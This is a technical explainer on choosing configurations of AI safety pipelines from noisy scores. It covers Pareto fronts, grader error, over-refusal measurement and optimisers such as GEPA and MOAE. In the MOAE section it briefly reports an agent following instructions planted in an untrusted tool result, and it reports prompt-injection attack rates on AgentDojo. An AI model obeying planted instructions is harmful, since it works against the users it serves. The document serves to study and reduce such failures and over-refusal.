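# Choosing trade-offs from noisy evaluations when tuning AI safety pipelines

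## Competing objectives, Pareto fronts and noisy scores

A safety pipeline is a language model together with the prompts, filters, thresholds and routing code that govern what it answers. Developers tune it by changing one of these parts, running the new version on a set of test requests, and deciding whether to keep the change. That decision is hard because the goals conflict and every score has some error. A stricter filter that blocks more of the dangerous requests may also block more of the ordinary ones. The error arises because each score comes from a few hundred or a few thousand test requests, while the deployed system may answer millions.

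### The pipeline and what its developers measure

A request usually passes through an input filter first, often a small classifier that gives the text a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the pipeline returns a refusal without running the main model. Otherwise the routing code sends the request to a model whose system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) describes which requests to decline. Another filter may check the answer before it reaches the user. Developers can move a threshold, reword the system prompt, replace a filter, or route doubtful requests to a more cautious model. A candidate is a proposed configuration of all these settings, and the incumbent is the configuration it would replace.

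Developers judge a configuration on three objectives. Task quality is the share of legitimate tasks that the pipeline does correctly, or its mean score on them. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers, which requires a separate test set of such requests. No single rate is informative alone. For example, a pipeline that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero.

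One candidate dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Developers see only the observed front, which they compute from measured scores. The true front, defined by the unknown true rates, may have different members.

An acceptance rule decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent or joins the set that the developers keep. The selection set contains the items whose scores are used in that decision. A held-out set contains items from the same distribution as the selection set, but none that were used to propose or choose candidates. An out-of-distribution split contains held-out items from topics, sources or request types absent from tuning.

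### An example with three configurations

Suppose a team is comparing its current pipeline with two candidates, A and B. It scores all three for quality on 200 legitimate tasks and for false refusals on a separate set of 200 legitimate requests. The numbers are invented, and they omit harmful compliance for now to keep the arithmetic short.

| Configuration | Task quality | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
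| Incumbent | 80% (160 of 200) | 10% (20 of 200) |
| A | 82% (164 of 200) | 11% (22 of 200) |
| B | 79% (158 of 200) | 7% (14 of 200) |

A is best on quality, followed by the incumbent and then B, and the order is reversed on refusals. No configuration dominates another, so all three lie on the observed front.

For a share p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 2.8 percentage points for the incumbent's quality and 2.1 points for its false refusal rate. If the errors of the two configurations are independent, the standard error of a difference is larger, at 3.9 points for A's 2-point gain in quality (four tasks) and 2.8 points for B's 3-point reduction in false refusals. Differences of this size are common between configurations whose true rates are equal.

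Choosing B also depends on whether the team would give up a point of quality for fewer refusals even if both numbers were exact. A team's non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening it will tolerate on an objective. The team can't derive this margin from a statistical method, so it has to choose one itself before seeing the scores.

### Sampled prompts and repeated answers

The standard errors above combine two kinds of variation that are reduced in different ways. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of test prompts, since other prompts would have served equally well. Prediction noise arises because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. By the law of total variance, the variances from these two sources add up to the total variance.

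Let D be the variance, from prompt to prompt, of each prompt's long-run average result. Let G be the variance between repeated answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. If a team runs each of n prompts R times, independently, and takes the mean of everything, then

variance of the mean = (D + G/R) / n.

Repeating runs on the same prompts shrinks only the G term. Suppose the incumbent always refuses 8% of legitimate requests, refuses another 4% half the time, and never refuses the rest. Its true false-refusal rate is 10%, with D = 0.08 and G = 0.01. One run over 200 prompts gives a standard error of 2.12 percentage points. Five runs over the same 200 prompts require five times as many responses and reduce the standard error only to 2.02 points. One run over 1,000 different prompts requires the same number of responses as those five runs and reduces it to 0.95 points.

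When a team re-runs a pipeline on a fixed prompt set, the average score converges on the pipeline's score for that set, but the error from having drawn those prompts remains. The literature on noisy optimisation can mislead on this point. In *Evolutionary Algorithms for solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe (2021) model noise as a random value added afresh to the score at each evaluation, and they note that one can handle it by evaluating many times and averaging. This works in their model because the average converges on the true score.

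For comparing two configurations, though, much of the data noise can cancel. If both answer the same prompts, a batch of unusually hard prompts lowers both scores. The quantity that matters is then the difference between candidate and incumbent on each prompt. Write D′ for the variance of the long-run average difference from prompt to prompt. If the two configurations generate their answers independently,

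variance of the mean difference = (D′ + (G of candidate + G of incumbent)/R) / n,

and D′ equals the two separate D terms minus twice their covariance. The more alike the configurations are across prompts, the larger the covariance and the smaller D′.

With right-or-wrong scoring and a single run, only items on which the candidate and incumbent get different results (discordant items) contribute to the difference. If, out of n items, the candidate alone succeeds on b and the incumbent alone on c, the estimated variance of the difference is [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n. Candidate A's 2-point gain could come from 8 wins and 4 losses, with a standard error of 1.7 points, or from 22 wins and 18 losses, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The average scores are the same in both cases, so a team that stores only averages can't calculate the standard error of the difference.

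Wang measured how much pairing helps on tests of correctness. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. When Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on a benchmark of software repairs, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise.

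A small change to a safety pipeline resembles that last case, since the new and current versions share nearly everything. Repeated runs would therefore be more useful for judging a change than for estimating a rate. But Wang acknowledges that all his data come from tests of correctness. The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. On one code-reasoning benchmark, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2. Whether refusals follow the same pattern depends on how often they change from run to run.

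### How much refusals vary between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A separate model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once across the 20 settings.

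That range mixes chance with the effect of temperature, which a deployed pipeline holds fixed. When only the seed varied, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, and 12.6% to 23.6% did at temperature 1.0. Some of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance, which many teams would not distinguish. When Larsen reran the 20-setting analysis with two labels instead of three, the average share of unstable prompts fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if they counted as refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority label of five runs on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

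Instability varied by topic. Of the 112 requests that keyword matching classed as concerning copyright, 89% had no label that applied to at least 16 of the 20 responses, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were this unstable. Borderline requests are also the ones that a new threshold or a reworded system prompt is most likely to affect, so prediction noise may be worst where tuning has its effect. Larsen used only harmful prompts, so the results apply to harmful compliance, and false refusals of legitimate requests may fluctuate at a different rate.

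Setting the temperature to zero does not make a pipeline repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between temperature-zero runs. The mix of requests that the hardware processes together changes the order of its arithmetic, which flips one word choice, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Verdicts flipped on 1.0% to 4.3% of the measured cells, but the flips nearly cancelled in the averages. The variance formula shows why. If two runs disagree on a share f of prompts, G is f/2, so even at the upper figure, independent flips on 200 prompts would add a standard error of only about 1.0 point, compared with the 2 or 3 points that come from sampling the prompts. This is minor for a mean score, but it is as large as the effect when a team is trying to detect a 1-point difference between candidate and incumbent.

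### Errors made by the grader

In most large evaluations, a language model labels each response as a refusal or not. A larger test set reduces sampling error but does not average out the model's labelling mistakes.

Two numbers describe the grader. For false refusals, sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it marks as refusals, and specificity is the share of real answers that it marks as answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected measured rate:

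measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

A grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 would report a false refusal rate of 10% as 13.5% and a rate of 7% as 10.95%, shrinking the gap between them from 3 percentage points to 2.55. This grader overestimates the rate when the true value is below one third and underestimates it when the true value is above one third.

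Safety rates are usually near zero, where false alarms can greatly inflate the measured rate. If the same grader checks for harmful compliance and the true rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged responses are false alarms. An insensitive grader can instead make the measured rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-transaction agents, describes an automatic grader that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and concludes that a near-zero measured rate from such a grader is uninformative about the true rate.

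A team that knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. It has to estimate them from responses that people have labelled, and that estimate has errors of its own. The variance that Lee and colleagues derive for the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²,

where p is the measured rate, t the corrected rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of human-labelled refusals and answers. With 200 prompts and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected 10% in the example has a standard error of 3.7 points, against 2.1 for a perfect grader. The correction removes the bias and charges for it in variance. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is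 then close to zero.

If the grader makes the same errors on the candidate and the incumbent, their expected order stays the same even without correction. That assumption may not hold. For example, a reworded system prompt may lead the model to open its answers with a disclaimer, and a grader that mistakes disclaimers for refusals will then penalise the candidate for its style. Graders can also label identical text differently. Larsen found 154 prompts for which one model returned identical text in all five runs at temperature 0, and the grader gave mixed labels on 9 of them.

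### A front made of noise

Noise does more than blur the position of candidates on the front. It can produce a front where none exists.

Suppose a candidate and an incumbent have equal true rates on all m objectives, and the errors are independent between objectives and continuous, so that exact ties do not occur. The incumbent then scores better on any one objective with probability one half. It dominates the candidate only if it scores better on all of them, which has probability 2^(−m). A rule that keeps every candidate the incumbent does not dominate will therefore keep a change that has no effect with probability 1 − 2^(−m), which is 75% with two objectives and 87.5% with three.

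Worse candidates also get through. Suppose a candidate is truly worse on every objective by one standard error of the measured difference, which for A's comparison with the incumbent would be about 4 points of quality and 3 points of false refusals. If the errors are normally distributed, the candidate still appears non-dominated 29% of the time with two objectives and 40% with three.

With many candidates the expected size of the front has an exact formula. Take N candidates with identical true rates and two objectives, and sort them from best to worst on measured quality. Only candidates earlier in the list can dominate the one in position u, and it survives if it has the best measured refusal rate among the first u. Since all orders are equally likely, the probability of that is 1/u. The expected number of survivors is

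1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

the harmonic number H(N). For 48 candidates it is 4.46.

For three objectives, sort on quality again. The candidate in position u now survives if none of the earlier ones beats it on both remaining objectives. In other words, it has to lie on the two-objective front of the first u candidates. That front has H(u) members on average, so by symmetry the probability is H(u)/u, and the expected total is

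H(1)/1 + H(2)/2 + … + H(N)/N.

For 48 candidates this comes to 10.75. The same step works for any number of further objectives, and *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) states the general recursion.

| Identical candidates | Two objectives | Three objectives | Four objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 48 | 4.5 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
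| 96 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 27.3 |

The Pareto front grows slowly as a team tests more candidates but quickly as it adds objectives, because each new objective gives a candidate another chance to beat a rival on at least one. A team that splits harmful compliance into separate rates for weapons, fraud and self-harm goes from three objectives to five, and should expect a large share of its candidates to look non-dominated regardless of merit. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that when the number of objectives grows faster than about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, the chance that any candidate dominates another goes to zero.

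In the example with A and B, three configurations with equal true rates would all land on a two-objective front one time in six. The observed front of three is therefore not strong evidence for or against a trade-off.

The counts are the same for any continuous error distribution, because dominance depends only on ranks. They do depend on other assumptions about the errors. Errors on different objectives may be correlated. If a team measures quality and false refusals on the same prompts, and a refused task counts as a failed one, a lucky draw improves both scores together and the front of identical candidates contains fewer candidates. "Identical" here means that candidates have equal true rates but independent errors. In practice, candidates also share prompts and most of their components, so many of them will give the same result on nearly every item.

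Scores can also tie. On 200 prompts, a rate can only be a multiple of half a percentage point, and the harmful compliance rate may be exactly zero for most candidates. Jacobovic and Zuk show that if a candidate leaves the front whenever another equals or beats it on every objective, rounding can only lower a candidate's chance of staying. The definition of dominance used here lets exact duplicates stay, so rounding can raise or lower the number of candidates on the front. When every candidate scores zero on harmful compliance, that objective cannot separate them, and the expected size of the front falls back from 10.8 to about 4.5.

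### Why the best measured score tends to be too high

A measured score is a true score plus an error, so a team that picks the highest of many measured scores selects partly for lucky errors. A middling candidate with a lucky set of prompts can beat a better one with an unlucky set. Even if the errors average zero over all the candidates, the winner's error tends to be favorable, so its measured score will, on average, exceed its true one. For false refusals and harmful compliance, where lower is better, the best measured rate tends to be too low. The effect grows with the number of candidates and with the size of the noise relative to the real differences between them. A formula in the discussion of testing gives its exact size.

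Selection overfitting is the choice of a configuration because it happens to suit the selection items or their noise. It can happen without anyone doing anything improper. A configuration's inflation is its selection-set score minus its held-out score. Overstatement is the winner's gain over the incumbent on the selection set minus its gain on held-out items. It can differ from the winner's inflation because the incumbent also won an earlier selection, so its score may also be inflated.

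Every point on a front has this problem. Each candidate is there because it looked good on something, and those at the ends had the best score on one objective. With 48 identical candidates, a team would see ten or eleven apparent operating points, from "high quality, more refusals" to "cautious but safe", and could spend a long time deciding which to deploy, even though the differences would mostly disappear on new prompts.

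### Refusals and harmful compliance across 21 models

Real configurations do differ, and people usually expect false refusals and harmful compliance to trade off. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested this on 21 openly available models. They measured the false refusal rate on harmless prompts and the harmful compliance rate on toxic ones, using a language model to label each response. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032, p = 0.89).

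On OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied harmfully with 0.30% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless requests but complied harmfully with 29.71% of the toxic ones. Those two results fit a trade-off, but Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%) and Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%).

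With 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, which leaves room for a moderate trade-off. The estimate also depends heavily on one model, Airavata. The paper's per-model table lists 22 models, and the OR-Bench figures reproduce r = −0.032 when Llama-3.3-70B, which also served as the main grader, is left out. Leaving out Airavata as well moves the correlation to about −0.40 (p ≈ 0.08). Grader error adds further uncertainty, because random error in one of two quantities pulls their correlation towards zero. Al Hasan and Biswas had a second model grade all the responses, and the two graders agreed almost perfectly on the models' false refusal rates (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). Still, Qwen-2.5-7B and Airavata differ on both rates by much more than the margins of error, so some models are plainly better than others on both.

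Lowering the threshold on a fixed risk score blocks every request that the filter blocked before, plus some more. If the rest of the pipeline stays the same, the false refusal rate cannot fall and the harmful compliance rate cannot rise. This holds whatever the correlation between models from different companies, so that correlation does not show that a team can tighten the threshold in its own pipeline without increasing false refusals.

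Four invented points show how both facts can be true. One model has 2% false refusals and 10% harmful compliance at a lenient threshold, and 10% and 2% at a strict one. A weaker model has 10% and 18% at its lenient threshold, and 18% and 10% at its strict one. Within each model, the stricter threshold lowers harmful compliance by 8 percentage points and raises false refusals by the same amount. Across all four points, the correlation between the two rates is zero because the difference in quality between the models offsets the trade-off within each. The 21 models in the audit differ in training data, size and safety training, and each appears at a single setting, so the audit cannot separate the two effects.

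A new threshold moves the pipeline along the filter's existing trade-off curve. Changing the classifier or the system prompt can shift the curve itself and lower both rates together, but it can also raise one or both, and the team has only noisy scores to judge the result by.

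## Keeping every candidate that looks non-dominated

The most permissive acceptance rule keeps a candidate in an archive unless another one dominates it on the measured scores. In the earlier example, the archive would hold A, B and the incumbent, and the team would choose among them later.

### Reasons to postpone the choice

A mistaken rejection is harder to undo than a mistaken acceptance. A team can drop an archived configuration at any time, for instance after scoring it on more prompts, but it can only recover a discarded one by finding it again. Suppose the team looks only at quality and discards B because it scored one point lower. If users later complain about refusals, the team will no longer have B, which refused less often, or any configurations it might have built from B.

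An archive also gives a search more places to start from. A system prompt that does poorly overall may contain one good paragraph on medical questions, which a later edit could combine with a better prompt. A search that only edits the current best version will miss such combinations.

The more certain a team wants to be about each candidate, the fewer candidates it can test. With 10,000 model runs, it can test 10 candidates on 1,000 prompts each or 100 candidates on 100 prompts each. If good changes are rare, testing many candidates roughly may find more of them than testing a few carefully.

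A team may also not know how much quality it would give up for fewer refusals until it sees the available trade-offs. A search that maximises a weighted sum of the objectives needs the weights at the start, so a team that changes its mind usually has to search again. With an archive, the team can apply its new preference to the candidates it already has.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimiser that uses several of these ideas. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe it, a language model reads records of a system's failures and rewrites the system's prompts. GEPA first splits the available examples into a feedback set, which supplies those records, and a validation set, which it uses to compare candidates. It scores the original system on every validation example and then repeats five steps until the budget runs out:

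1. It chooses a parent. For each validation example, GEPA lists the candidates that share the highest score so far. It removes any that others dominate and picks one of the rest at random. A candidate's chance is proportional to the number of examples on which it has the top score.
2. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three examples from the feedback set and records the reasoning, the tool calls and the evaluator's comments.
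3. A language model reads these records, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites one of the system's prompts.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three examples and discards it unless its total score is strictly higher than the parent's.
5. If the new version passes, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

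The front in step 1 has one axis per validation example, rather than one per objective, such as task quality or false refusals. With 300 validation examples, all 300 axes measure the same kind of success, so the front does not represent a trade-off between goals. A prompt stays on the front if it solves an example that no other prompt solves, which keeps the parents varied. PUPA, one of the paper's four benchmarks, does have two goals, answering well and not leaking personal information to an untrusted model, but the experiment combined them into one score before the search began.

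Varied parents seem to help. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA averaged 61.28 on the four test sets, compared with 54.89 when it always edited the candidate with the best average. It scored higher on every benchmark, by 4.0 to 8.2 points. The sampling error from the test examples is at most about 2 points on the average difference, but this excludes variation between runs of the optimiser, which the comparison doesn't report. Both versions used the same test in step 4, so the result doesn't show how strict that test should be. The conference version of *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers six tasks and reports an average advantage of 6 points over a reinforcement learning method, down from 10 in the first version.

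Testing proposals on a minibatch before validating them in full lets GEPA try many more proposals in the same number of runs. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark with 300 validation examples, GEPA reached its best result after 6,438 runs, of which only 737 were on training examples. The remaining 5,701 are enough to validate 19 systems, including the original. Each proposal takes six training runs, three for the parent and three for the new version, so GEPA could test about 120 proposals to find the 18 it validated. If it had validated every proposal in full, the same number of runs would have covered about 20.

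### What three examples can decide

Suppose each example is simply right or wrong, and examples are independent. Let w be the probability that only the new version gets an example right (a win), l the probability that only the parent does (a loss), and t = 1 − w − l the probability that both get the same result. The new version passes if it has more wins than losses, which has probability

3wt² + 3w²t + w³ + 3w²l.

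| True effect of the change | Wins | Losses | Passes if it must improve | Passes if ties count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points better | 15% | 5% | 35% | 90% |
| No difference | 10% | 10% | 22% | 78% |
| 10 points worse | 5% | 15% | 10% | 65% |

The strict rule accepts about a fifth of the changes that make no difference and a tenth of the harmful ones. It also rejects 65% of the changes that would raise accuracy by 10 points, mostly because the two versions often get the same result on all three examples. If a third of proposals fall in each row, 52% of those that pass are improvements, 33% make no difference and 15% are harmful. The test improves the mix of candidates, but it rejects many good ones before they can enter the archive.

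These rates assume a randomly drawn minibatch, and a new version can beat its parent only if the parent failed at least one of the three examples. A parent with 80% accuracy gets all three right 51% of the time. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, a guide for a programming framework that includes GEPA, the reflection step skips examples with perfect scores by default, so the model has no failures to work on in such a minibatch. For minibatches with at least one failure, the pass rates under the strict rule rise to 71%, 45% and 21%.

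The model also writes the edit from these same three examples, so it may write a rule that fits only a question it has just seen fail. The new version will then do better on the minibatch than elsewhere. A separate validation set exposes this, but DSPy reuses the training set for validation if the user supplies nothing else, and GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that this leads to overfitting. DSPy's parameter reference recommends the smallest validation set that still represents the task, so that the budget covers more candidates. However, a smaller set gives noisier scores. At 60% accuracy, reducing the set from 300 examples to 75 doubles the standard error from 2.8 to 5.7 points.

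Three examples provide almost no information about harmful compliance. A pipeline that answers 2% of harmful requests has a 94% chance of showing no failures on three of them, and one that answers 4% has an 88% chance, so the minibatch would rarely detect a change that doubled the rate. GEPA's experiments did not measure harmful compliance, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare failure.

### Objective fronts and acceptance rules in the current software

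*Candidate Selection Strategies*, part of GEPA's official documentation, now lists four types of front. The original "instance" front, which has one axis per example, is still the default in the main function. An "objective" front has one axis per objective, a "hybrid" front combines both kinds of axis, and a "cartesian" front has one axis for every pair of example and objective. A safety team could therefore supply task quality, false refusals and harmful compliance as separate scores, with the last two reversed so that higher is better.

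The objective front is narrower than a Pareto front because it includes only the candidates with the best score on at least one objective. In the three-configuration example, the incumbent is on the Pareto front but is best on neither objective, so GEPA would never choose it as a parent. The documentation describes this limitation and gives code for sampling from the full non-dominated set. The limitation matters when scores are noisy because the objective front concentrates the search on the top scorers for each objective, whose scores are the most likely to have been inflated by luck.

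Users can also adjust the test in step 4. According to GEPA's *Acceptance Criterion*, the minibatch total must strictly improve by default, but users can choose a built-in option that accepts ties or write their own rules. One example rule accepts a candidate if any objective improves across the minibatch. If each objective behaves as in the table and the errors are independent, a change with no effect passes this rule 39% of the time with two objectives and 53% with three. A change that is 10 points worse on all three objectives passes 28% of the time.

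DSPy's interface has no named argument for the type of front or the acceptance rule, although it can pass extra options to the underlying library. It returns the program with the highest aggregate score, so a team that wants a particular trade-off has to save the run's detailed results and choose a program from them.

### An archive with safety as an objective

*MOAE* (Multi-Objective Agent Evolution; Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive with separate objectives, one of which is safety. It tunes an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) afresh for each user request. A candidate consists of a short policy for planning, using tools, checking results and stopping, plus one complete run under that policy. Evaluators score the run on task performance, trajectory quality (whether the tool calls were valid, sufficient and economical) and safety risk (how far untrusted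 text in tool results influenced the agent).

The search begins with one run under the default policy. In each generation, it selects one parent per objective, the archived candidate with the best score on that objective. The trajectory and safety parents must also have a task score within 0.02 of the best in the archive, a limit that Jiang and colleagues call the retention tolerance. Without this limit, the safety parent could be an agent that avoids all risk by doing nothing useful. A language model then reads the evaluator's diagnosis and writes a new policy, and the agent runs again. New candidates enter the archive if nothing dominates them, and the search removes any candidates they dominate. Each request takes seven runs, one to start and three in each of two generations.

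MOAE applies the user's preference only after the search. Let u_j(c) be candidate c's score on objective j, oriented so that higher is better, and let c₀ be the starting run. A candidate is eligible if

u_j(c) ≥ u_j(c₀) − ε_j

for every protected objective j, where ε_j is the degradation that the user permits. MOAE then ranks the eligible candidates by a fixed order of priorities. The limit ε_j resembles a non-inferiority margin, but the rule compares measured scores without allowing for their error. In the experiments Jiang and colleagues permitted no degradation in task performance or safety, and they ranked eligible candidates by trajectory quality, then safety, then task performance. The starting run is always eligible, and with the Gemma model MOAE returned it for 79 of 180 travel requests.

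One of those requests was for a three-day family trip from Columbus to Newark within a budget of $1,200. The starting run scored 0.650 on the task and 0.937 on trajectory quality. Its risk was 0.900, partly because the agent had followed instructions in an untrusted tool result. All three first-generation candidates raised the task score to 0.975. One of them never added up the total cost, so the model wrote a policy that included this check. The resulting second-generation run scored 1.000 on the task and 0.980 on trajectory quality, with a risk of 0.230. Another second-generation run had a lower risk, 0.200, but scored 0.975 on the task and 0.947 on trajectory quality, so neither run dominated the other. MOAE returned the run with the cost check because trajectory quality had the highest priority.

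MOAE improved all three average scores for all three models across the 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips with many constraints. Jiang and colleagues also tested a baseline that ran the unchanged policy seven times and chose among the results using the same final rule.

| Model | Measure | Starting run | Best of seven reruns | MOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Task score | 0.493 | 0.557 | 0.585 |
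| Qwen3-30B | Safety risk | 0.533 | 0.369 | 0.400 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Task score | 0.748 | 0.816 | 0.844 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Safety risk | 0.304 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Task score | 0.631 | 0.705 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Safety risk | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.179 |

Choosing among reruns of the same policy produced 70% to 78% of MOAE's gain in task score. A traveller planning a single trip benefits from this gain, because they receive the itinerary from the lucky run. A team tuning a safety pipeline needs a configuration that will work on future requests, and one lucky run does not improve the results on those. The gain measured on TravelPlanner is therefore larger than such a team would get from an archive of single runs.

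The paper gives no intervals for the changes in the table. It does give intervals for a repeat of the experiment, with three random seeds and another set of requests, that compared MOAE with a rival method, MOCHA-Select. MOAE's trajectory quality was higher by 0.034 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.066), but the means in the paper's own table are 0.991 and 0.988, a difference of only 0.003, so I would not rely much on that interval. The intervals for task score and safety generally included zero.

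The second benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether agents can do their work while attackers try to plant instructions. For this benchmark, the paper gives intervals for the changes from the starting agent.

| Setting | Change in task success, points (95% interval) | Change in trajectory quality (95% interval) | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tool knowledge | +7.81 (1.56 to 15.63) | +0.261 (0.163 to 0.365) | 0% and 0% |
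| Gemma, direct injection | +3.23 (0 to 8.06) | +0.174 (0.092 to 0.257) | 4.84% and 0% |
| Qwen3, official attacks | +12.50 (4.69 to 20.31) | +0.042 (0.019 to 0.069) | 9.38% and 0% |

Reruns account for less of the improvement here. They raised task success by almost nothing with Gemma and by about half as much as MOAE did with Qwen3, so the rewritten policies probably contributed to the improvement. The safety evidence is thin because each setting had only about 64 attacked cases. Even with no successful attacks in 64 cases, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 4.6%.

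Each archived point comes from a single run, so if the starting run went badly by chance, almost any rerun would pass as no worse. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule prevents only measured regressions and does not guarantee better expected performance. They also had a second evaluator score the finished runs, and it agreed with the original choice for 85.6% of requests. Because it scored the same runs, this tests the evaluator's reliability but not whether a policy would do as well again.

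The experiments support postponing the preference. With Gemma, the same search produced both the safest run for each request, with an average risk of 0.063 and a task score of 0.650, and the run with the highest task score, with 0.247 and 0.871. Evidence that the archive improves the search is weaker. At least one new candidate beat the starting run on all three objectives for about 25 of the 180 requests (13.9%) with the archive and about 16 (8.9%) without it. Jiang and colleagues caution that several of the intervals in this comparison overlap.

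### More candidates per round

Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, tested the effect of giving an archive more candidates to choose from. MAGE extends a reimplementation of GEPA with a Pareto front over accuracy, prompt length and a safety score. The paper reports only accuracy for the prompt optimisation experiments, so they don't measure the trade-off with safety. On hard arithmetic problems, with 30 training and 50 test questions, the version with the front averaged 39.3% with three candidates per round and 55.6% with five, while the standard deviation between runs rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points.

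Increasing the pool from three candidates to five raised the score by 16.3 points. Singh reports a gain of 21.6 points, but that is relative to GEPA's 34.0%. With only five runs of the three-candidate version and three runs of the five-candidate version, the 16.3-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points. Singh calls the experiment preliminary, and it cannot establish that five candidates are better than three, but it suggests that a larger pool can make the outcome of a single run much less predictable.

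All the GEPA and MAGE versions also did worse on this test than the original, unoptimised prompt, which scored 62.4%. In one GEPA run, training accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, so the decline wasn't visible in the scores that guided the search. A larger archive can't correct for training examples that favour worse prompts.

### Lucky candidates in the archive

The main objection to permissive archives is that they collect lucky candidates. With three objectives and 48 identical candidates, noise alone would leave about 11 on the front. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide to the AlphaEvolve code optimiser, describes a related problem in which too many metrics make almost every program best on at least one, and the search spends most of its time on parents that do well on trivial or noisy metrics. The guide advises using three to five metrics. It also warns that passing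 separate scores for five benchmarks can lead to overfitting on some of them, whereas passing only their sum generalised better to unseen benchmarks.

Noise can also look like useful variety. GEPA's FAQ distinguishes the score of the best single prompt from the score from choosing the best prompt for each validation example, and it treats a large gap as a sign that different prompts have learned different strategies. But if 10% of the examples are coin flips for every prompt, choosing the best of ten identical prompts for each example afterwards would appear to gain about 5 points over their average score.

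A team can keep a lucky candidate in the archive without deploying it. It can score the finished front again on new prompts and remove candidates whose advantage disappears. This addresses the worry about deployment, provided the team collects new data. GEPA makes its final choice using the same validation scores that guided the search, which overstates the chosen candidate's performance by an amount that later experiments have measured.

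Re-scoring candidates at the end cannot recover the runs spent improving a parent that scored well by luck. By default, GEPA scores each accepted candidate on the validation set once, so it keeps editing a lucky candidate until the search ends. A permissive archive also adds runs to the final check. Scoring 11 candidates on 1,000 new prompts each takes 11,000 runs, more than GEPA used for its whole search on HotpotQA. A team could reduce the number of runs by starting with the candidates most likely to be truly non-dominated, but it would need an estimate of that probability as well as the measured scores.

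## Ranking candidates by the probability of dominance

With noisy scores, a team can only say that one candidate probably dominates another. Researchers in noisy multi-objective optimisation therefore estimate that probability and re-evaluate the candidates whose place on the Pareto front is uncertain. A team with a large archive could use the same estimates to decide which configurations to rescore first.

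### From two scores to a probability

Suppose candidate i beats candidate j by d on one objective, and their scores have standard errors s_i and s_j. Assume that the errors are normal and independent, and that the team had no prior opinion about the true difference (a flat prior). The true difference then has a normal distribution with mean d and variance s_i² + s_j², so

P(i is truly better) = Φ(d / √(s_i² + s_j²)),

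where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the errors are also independent between objectives, the probability that i dominates j is the product of these terms over all objectives.

In the earlier three-configuration example, B scored 1 point lower than the incumbent on quality and had 3 points fewer false refusals. The formula gives B a probability of 0.40 of being better on quality and 0.86 of being better on refusals, so B dominates the incumbent with probability 0.35. The incumbent dominates B with probability 0.08, which leaves a probability of 0.57 that there is a real trade-off. A dominates the incumbent with probability 0.26 and is dominated by it with probability 0.19, which leaves 0.55 for a trade-off. The observed front does not distinguish between A and B, but B is more likely than A to dominate the incumbent and less likely to be dominated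 by it.

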